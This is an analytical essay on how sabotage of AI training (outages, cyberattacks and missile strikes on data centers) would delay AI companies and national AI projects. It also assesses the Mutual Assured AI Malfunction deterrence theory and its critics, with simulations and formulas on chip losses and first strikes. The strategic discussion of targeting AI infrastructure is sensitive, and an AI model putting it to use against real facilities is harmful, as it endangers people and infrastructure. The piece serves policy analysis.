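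If sabotage had delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by 45 days, OpenAI would have kept selling GPT-6 Astra into the new year. By OpenAI's figures, that model matched Fable 5.2 on the test but cost 25 percent more. OpenAI could have cut the price and accepted a lower margin, so the delay would probably have lost it some revenue but few customers. But the comparison rests on a single test that OpenAI chose to publish, and another test might have shown the older model behind.

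A short delay can also set a company back for longer if it hurts fundraising. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on investors' expectations. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares on a stock exchange, according to *Anthropic lansează Claude Fable 5.2* (Moise, 2026). A long and visible stop just before a listing or a funding round could reduce the amount a company raises, and therefore the number of chips it can buy for the next model. There is no good estimate of the size of this effect. A company with strong sales and cash in the bank could postpone the listing, while a smaller one might have to accept worse terms.

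Developers seem to think that delays matter. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reports that it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, partly out of concern about what would happen if one developer paused and the others did not.

### Whether a delay compounds

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. If a model is late, researchers work without it for longer, which could make the next model late too. If so, a 45-day delay might keep growing long after the cluster is running again.

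Whether it would grow or fade depends on how strong the feedback is. Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress would keep accelerating without any more staff or chips. In simplified form, their condition is:

**Return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1**

The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so it is about 1. The 6.5 is the number of capability index points that a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises 2.7-fold, a factor that simplifies the mathematics. The remaining term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means that each additional index point has to make research more than about 15 percent more productive.

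The best available estimate is that each additional point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower.

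In the model, a setback shrinks over time if the feedback is below the threshold and grows if it is above. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so a delayed developer has easier discoveries left to make than it would have had without the delay. Below the threshold, this lets it regain some of the lost ground.

Even a setback that fades can add to the delay at first. Suppose the delayed model is 3 points better than the one researchers already use. If each point raises their effective research effort by 9 percent, working without the new model reduces that effort by 23 percent, and they lose about 10 days' worth of research over a 45-day delay. At 15 percent per point, they lose about 15 days' worth. Both losses are noticeable but far from a runaway effect.

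Other evidence from 2026 also suggests the feedback is still fairly weak. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Moise reports that Claude now helps write more than 90 percent of the company's merged code changes. If code were the main constraint, progress should have sped up sharply. Yet the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own rate of progress. This is probably because much of the code is routine and researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

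The feedback seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model rated "high" for the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows, in a mathematical model, that gains can start to build on one another before any acceleration is visible, so a straight trend line does not rule this out. A developer could therefore cross that threshold without knowing it, and a delay at that point would matter far more than the 1.8-point conversion suggests.

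If delays do start to compound, an outage that takes down experiments may do more damage than one that stops the largest training run. Research depends on the chips that run experiments and coding models, and final training runs use only about a tenth of a developer's research computing. Losing the experiments could slow every later model, whereas researchers would still have their existing tools if only the final run stopped.

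### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

The closest real comparison is OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in, which covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI held back some larger runs for longer. *Path to Astra* (2026) says these were for future versions of Astra and that the largest restarted on August 28. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

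OpenAI took the lead despite the pauses. When the pauses began, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by less than a point on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after the large run restarted, and moved about 2 points ahead of Anthropic. The two companies were level on Artificial Analysis's index, but Astra used about a third as many tokens per task as Fable 5.1.

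Fable 5 had been first for about twelve weeks by then, longer than any model since early 2025. The pauses probably delayed Astra by a few weeks at most. OpenAI acknowledges that it delayed parts of the model's development and release, which fits with Fable 5's long lead, but twelve weeks is within the range of earlier gaps. The delay also gave the company time to strengthen Astra's safeguards, some of which it would have needed anyway.

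Any effect on later models is harder to see. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI had paused training again in September. Earlier in 2026, the company's main releases were four to eleven weeks apart. That gap was therefore at the long end of the normal range, and no one can know how good the model would have been without the pauses.

The direct costs were bearable. OpenAI told Fortune that it had "incurred great cost," and outside experts estimated that it had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in. The three-day outage in the worked example would waste about $72 million of computing at cloud prices. The new safeguards may cost more in the long run than the pause did. *OpenAI Halts Its Largest Frontier Training Run* (Park, 2026) puts the overhead at about 20 percent of the inference computing that OpenAI monitors, or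 two weeks' worth of that computing every ten weeks. The article is a weak source, because it wrongly reports that OpenAI had confirmed Astra's highest cybersecurity risk rating by August 7, when the company had said only that the model might reach that level.

Sabotage that stopped training for the same two weeks would probably do more harm than OpenAI's pause. OpenAI chose when to stop, kept its chips available for other work, and built safeguards that allowed it to release Astra and restart the large run. A sabotaged developer would spend the time getting back to where it had been. Its engineers would have to repair the site before training could resume, and they might not know for weeks when that would be.

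The comparison could also understate the harm from a delay. Two weeks is less than a third of the 45-day delay, and OpenAI had a nearly finished model to release. A developer that lost its cluster halfway through its most important run, with nothing else close to ready and a rival a few weeks behind, would be in a much weaker position than OpenAI was in August.

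## Whether sabotage can hold back a state's AI project

A government that falls behind in AI may fear for its security and go much further than a company would to stop a rival. Even so, sabotage would probably slow a large country's AI work without ending it. In a 2026 simulation of strikes on American and Chinese AI computing, strikes in the last year before superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) caused delays of at most three years. The heaviest strikes destroyed 90 percent of a country's AI chips and most of the new ones that followed. A power or cooling failure at one site would do far less damage, though it could still matter to a project that has no other site to use.

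### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out the best-known theory of how states might sabotage each other's AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

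*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning and answers critics. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might dominate every rival, even nuclear-armed ones. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully, and they would also suffer if the state lost control of it. Each rival therefore has reason to disrupt such a project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to start one.

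The theory works only if disruption is feasible, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are much easier to disrupt than to defend. Frontier training uses billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would take money and slow it down in its race with rivals.

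Threats would rise in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally hostilities that go beyond AI. David Abecassis explains in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that starting with the lowest step gives the other side a chance to back down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, though Abecassis writes for himself, not for MIRI as a whole.

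The 2026 strikes in the Gulf and Russia support the claim about buildings, which proved hard to protect in wartime. But a project is harder to disrupt than a building. In the worked example, where a site is lost for six months, a second cluster with 60 percent of the original capacity cuts the delay to 44 days.

### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM is partly a prediction that states will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, any rival that gets close to superintelligence. It is also a recommendation that governments cultivate this standoff, because it would be safer than an unrestrained race. A reader can accept either part without the other.

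In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, breaks the prediction into three premises. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
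| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three gives the chance that the whole prediction comes true:

**0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25**

These numbers are one analyst's judgment. The second premise is still useful because it sets a minimum delay of six months. Losing a single large site would cause a much shorter delay if the developer could move the run. A six-month delay would require losses at many sites, or repeated losses.

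Whether the standoff would be desirable depends on the alternatives. Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown and an American race that China does not resist. Someone who thinks researchers cannot make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one. Someone who thinks threats of sabotage make nuclear war much more likely would probably rather risk the race.

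### What destroying chips would achieve

The 2026 simulation sets a target equal to the amount of effective computing that superintelligence would require. Effective computing is physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling the efficiency counts as much as doubling the number of chips. The simulation projects how many chips each country will have and how fast its software will improve. It then removes some of a country's chips and measures how much later that country reaches the target.

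For chips, it combines a forecast of world supply with Epoch AI's data on large clusters. It estimates that China has about 14 percent of the world's AI computing now and will have 9 percent by the time of the strikes, assuming the United States will have closed off some of China's ways of getting foreign chips.

| What the strikes destroy | Effect on the country's progress |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 percent of existing chips, once | Very little delay |
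| Chip production | Up to nearly ten times as much delay if it happens early, but little once most of the chips the project needs are in place |
| Existing chips and chip production together | A similar maximum delay, but the effect fades less as superintelligence approaches |
| Both, followed by 90 percent of new chips every month | The longest delays |

It may seem odd that losing 90 percent of a country's chips does so little. The reason is that most of the chips it will own in two years do not exist yet. Suppose a country's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, and a strike destroys a share f of it. If new chips keep arriving as planned, then as a multiple of the original stock:

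**Stock after t years = 3.3ᵗ − f**

The next table uses this formula, which is separate from the simulation. "Behind schedule" means how much earlier the country would have had the same number of chips without the strike.

| Share destroyed | Time to regain the original stock | Behind schedule after one year | Behind schedule after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | 50 days | 14 days |
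| 90% | 6.5 months | 97 days | 26 days |

The gap closes quickly because the loss is fixed and the stock keeps growing, so a single loss matters less than one that continues. These figures understate the full delay because they leave out the research that the country could not do in the meantime.

### Concentrating the surviving chips

A government could also make better use of the chips it had left. In the simulation, it gives 90 percent of the country's surviving and new AI chips to the leading developer, which uses them only for research. This nearly cancels the delay from losing both existing chips and chip production. When the strikes hit only chip production, the leading developer can end up with more computing power than it would have had without the strikes.

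A rough calculation shows how. Suppose the leading developer normally has a quarter of the country's AI chips. The simulation assumes that 37 percent of such a developer's computing serves customers, which leaves 63 percent for research. As a share of the country's original total, its research computing is:

**0.25 × 0.63 = 16 percent**

Now suppose strikes destroy 80 percent of the country's chips and the developer receives nine-tenths of the rest:

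**0.20 × 0.90 = 18 percent**

The country has lost four-fifths of its chips, yet its leading project has slightly more computing power than before. The project would have less than before only if the strikes destroyed more than about 82 percent of the country's chips.

The real gain would probably be smaller. Chips taken from many owners would come from different generations and sit at separate sites with slow links between them, so one large training run could use only some of them. Experiments would be easier to spread across the sites. Other developers would have to give up their own research, and the leader might have learned from some of it. Customers would also lose services whose revenue helps pay for new chips, so a government that took the chips would probably have to pay for the next batch itself.

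### What the simulation assumes

The assumption most favorable to the country is that it keeps building on schedule. According to the simulation's documentation, strikes would frighten private investors and insurers, so the results apply to a government willing to spend whatever is necessary. If a country lost 90 percent of its chips and new deliveries also fell by half, it would be about ten months behind schedule after a year by the simple formula, compared with 97 days if deliveries stayed on schedule. After two years it would still be almost eight months behind.

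Chips also need buildings and power. If a strike damaged many sites, they would all need scarce transformers at the same time, so the simulation may understate how long a country would take to recover.

Its assumption of fast software progress has less predictable effects. Suppose a country had a tenth of its chips left and could get no more. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates they have recently, software progress alone would restore the country's former effective computing power in about two years. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, recovery would take nearly six years, and if it grew tenfold, one year. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so software would probably improve more slowly after the strike. The slowdown would be worse if AI systems were already doing much of the research.

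The simulation covers destroyed chips, not temporary stops, which should delay a project much less. If half of a country's AI chips lost power for 30 days and then all recovered, the country would lose only about 2 percent of its computing for the following year, assuming the same growth rate. A saboteur would have to cause such stops repeatedly to come close to the delays in the simulation.

### Whether a delay is enough

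Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that even a successful project would leave it worse off. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and he doubts that sabotage can provide it. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI work. Both sides slowed down, but neither cyberattacks nor physical strikes ever stopped development.

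He admits that the sample is small, and the outcome of an exercise depends partly on what its designers believe. Still, the simulation led to a similar conclusion in a different way. If a state thinks superintelligence would bring world dominance, a delay may not be enough to deter it. Its rivals might then threaten targets outside AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. A state that expects sabotage has to pay for protection with money it could have spent on research. It may also avoid the methods that alarm its rivals most, such as handing AI research over to AI systems entirely. If it continues anyway, its rivals at least learn how determined it is.

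The value of the extra time depends on how people use it. A year might let researchers make AI safer or let governments negotiate. But a country whose data centers have just been sabotaged by a rival would probably move its work to protected military sites and trust that rival even less. Its leaders would also have priorities other than safety research. A delay that both sides had agreed on would be considerably more useful.

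### Where the line would be

For MAIM to deter anyone, states need some idea of what would provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI improves gradually, while a nuclear launch is unmistakable. A country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

Defenders of MAIM propose a threshold at which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people. Abecassis thinks this leaves dangerously little time to react. An earlier threshold would be hard to set, because a model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research. Developers can also improve a model's abilities considerably after its main training, in ways they don't foresee. He would prefer to restrict chip production or large concentrations of computing, which outsiders can monitor more easily, even though this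 would delay some benefits of AI.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections allow months to years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold for retaliation. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Similarly, Delaney points out that nobody has said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but the uncertainty still restrains Russia.

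Those comparisons support MAIM only up to a point. A cyberattack on a power grid and an aircraft crossing a border are distinct events that officials notice when they happen. But AI systems already assist with AI research, so if the line is full automation, a foreign government would have to distinguish it from nearly full automation, probably with poor information.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's AI project is harder than MAIM's originators acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to open their data centers to inspection, and suggest technology that verifies where chips are. Abecassis finds this circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when a threat is justified.

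Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. This is probably true, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would reduce the danger. An attacker may not know whether its sabotage has worked. Nearly two months after the drone strikes on Yandex, the public could not tell whether the company had resumed training on its supercomputers. An intelligence agency would presumably know more, though perhaps not enough to choose its next step with confidence.

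### Attribution and retaliation

MAD works partly because the victim of a nuclear attack knows whom to retaliate against. Wildeford and Delaney argue that attacks involving AI could be much harder to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja think this matters little, because MAIM relies on disrupting a project in advance rather than retaliating afterward. A state that expects its project to break down has less reason to start it, whoever causes the breakdown.

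This is reasonable as long as the state recognizes the breakdowns as sabotage. A deliberate cooling failure could look much like the winter fault at Abilene, and a developer that thinks it was an accident will repair the site and carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to serve as warnings, but a government can heed a warning only if it knows who sent it and what they object to. An attacker that protects itself by staying secret therefore weakens its threat.

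An attack that the victim can trace carries the risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders might decide that the risk of war was worse than falling behind. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls that he and two colleagues at RAND warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side would watch the other so anxiously that it could easily mistake ordinary progress for an emergency.

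*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses the difference from nuclear deterrence in a formula. Let V be the value of winning, π the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the cost if it fails and I the cost of trying. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a first strike breaks even when V equals:

**V\* = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π**

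If I is 1 and D is 100, winning has to be worth 102 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and 910 if the chance is one in ten. Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike therefore discourage anyone from launching one.

In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser has no such protection. The winner dominates it completely, and if the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers too. Waiting is no longer safe, so both sides have a strong motive to act early. This supports the claim behind MAIM that states will want to interfere, but it also suggests that the result would be less stable than MAD.

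Much of that conclusion follows from the assumption of complete dominance, which the critics dispute. Wildeford and Delaney think a country that trailed in AI could probably keep enough working nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and might also steal the leader's models. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability once AI automates its own research.

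### Hidden and protected projects

A state that fears sabotage can hide its project, protect it or spread it over many sites. Wildeford and Delaney think underground data centers and distributed training could make an attack much less likely to succeed. But Delaney also says that computing is still very centralized, and that protecting it would take so much time and money that a rival might catch up.

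*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if frontier projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Defenses that make sabotage less likely to succeed could therefore make any attack that does happen more violent.

Precautions against ordinary outages, such as checkpoints at another site, replicas in separate buildings and a second cluster, also make a project harder to hold back. A sensible developer would want them in case of frost or a failed power transformer, but MAIM works best when projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protection that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. For people who favor MAIM, Delaney suggests stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity and placing data centers away from other important infrastructure, so that an attack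 would kill fewer people.

Companies seem very unlikely to accept that advice with tens of billions of dollars of hardware at risk. Weak security would also help thieves and terrorists, whom MAIM does not deter.

Recent proposals from RAND would make AI projects more resilient instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, while each spreads out and protects its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience makes an attack less tempting because it would achieve less, and a government that can absorb an attack has less reason to panic over an unexplained outage. But resilience does nothing to slow a reckless project, which is what MAIM's supporters mainly want to do.

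### When a short stop could still matter

Sabotage that stops a training run for a few days or weeks could hold back a state's AI project in some circumstances. The clearest case is a classified project with only one approved site, because it has to wait for repairs.

A short stop could also matter if AI were improving much faster than it is now. If automated research made progress five times as fast, a ten-day stop would lose as much progress as AI now makes in 50 days. That is about 2 points on Epoch AI's index, enough to erase a lead like OpenAI's in September 2026. This assumes the stop halted the research itself. The loss would be smaller if only a training run stopped while experiments continued elsewhere.

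In a crisis, a government might need a model by a particular date, perhaps to find weaknesses in its networks before an enemy does. A two-week delay would be serious if the model were due in ten days. But the government would usually still have a partly trained model. If a 90-day run stopped on day 80, the latest checkpoint would have had 89 percent of its training. Using the estimate that doubling training adds 4.5 points, the checkpoint would score about 0.8 points below the finished model. The shortfall would probably be somewhat larger, because developers usually plan the last part of a run to refine the model. The government would also need working hardware elsewhere to run the checkpoint.

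Losing chips sets a country back for longer if it cannot buy more. A large American company that lost 30 percent of a cluster could expect new chips within weeks or months. A country under sanctions might go without them for years, and work that took 12 months on the full cluster would take about 17 months on the remaining chips. Training might stop for three days, but every later model would be slower to train until the country replaced the lost chips.

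Repeated disruption is the only one of these conditions that an attacker can create. If two states sabotage each other, though, it might not change who is ahead. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and a ten-day setback every 30 days slows both sides by a third. The rival then needs six months instead of four to match the leader's present capability. The leader stays ahead, but both states have more time to negotiate.

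### The United States, China and smaller states

Before 2026, one objection to MAIM was that states saw AI training as normal business and attacks on data centers as unthinkable. The strikes on AWS and Yandex weakened that objection. In June 2026, after the AWS strikes and before the Yandex one, *AI Sovereignty* called it plausible that states would target data centers that train and run military AI, much as Cold War planners kept target lists of airfields and missile silos.

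Both sets of strikes took place in wars that had already begun, and there is no public evidence that either attacker was trying to stop a frontier run. Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons against Ukraine's strikes, but those strikes were a small part of a long war. A sudden attack on the United States or China in peacetime would be much more dangerous. Delaney notes that further attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

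The United States would be the hardest to hold back. Its companies have the most computing power, spread over many sites, and the best access to new chips. In the simulation, a delay of several years required losses at several dozen sites and in chip production. Mazarr writes of hundreds of AI-related targets and doubts that either country could hit them all without nuclear weapons. The two figures differ partly because they cover different things, but attacking even several dozen sites would require a major military campaign.

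The US government is less prepared to respond to sabotage than American companies are to recover from it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds a "significant gap" in US strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI. It recommends that the government commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, in a detailed, mostly classified plan and a shorter public statement that leaves some things vague.

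China has less computing power than the United States, and American export controls would make its lost chips harder to replace. Damage to chip production abroad would hurt China too, since it still relies on foreign chips, some of them smuggled. But its government could probably take control of the surviving chips faster than the US government could, and Delaney considers it the more unified decision-maker.

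China may also see less need for sabotage than MAIM assumes. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not expect China to fall decisively behind soon, and they care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. Theft would also often be more attractive than sabotage, since a stolen model would help China catch up immediately and a ten-day outage in Texas would not. These views could change quickly if American progress suddenly accelerated.

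Russia has little chance of competing at the frontier, and Delaney thinks this gives it more reason than China to sabotage others. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Threatening to sabotage Russia's AI projects in return would do little to deter it, because it has much less to lose. MAIM would then no longer be mutual, and the United States would have to deter Russia in some other way.

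Smaller states are the most exposed to a single attack. Yandex lost the use of all three of its supercomputers within four days, and a country with one national AI cluster could lose most of its training capacity in a day. A country like the UAE, which hosts data centers for foreign companies, faces a different problem. After the strikes, Amazon's customers could move their work to other regions, but the UAE could not quickly replace the local capacity.

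A small state can reduce the risk by keeping checkpoints abroad and reserving computing capacity with an ally. This would probably be cheaper than building a second site, but the ally could then cut off the project whenever it chose, without sabotaging anything.
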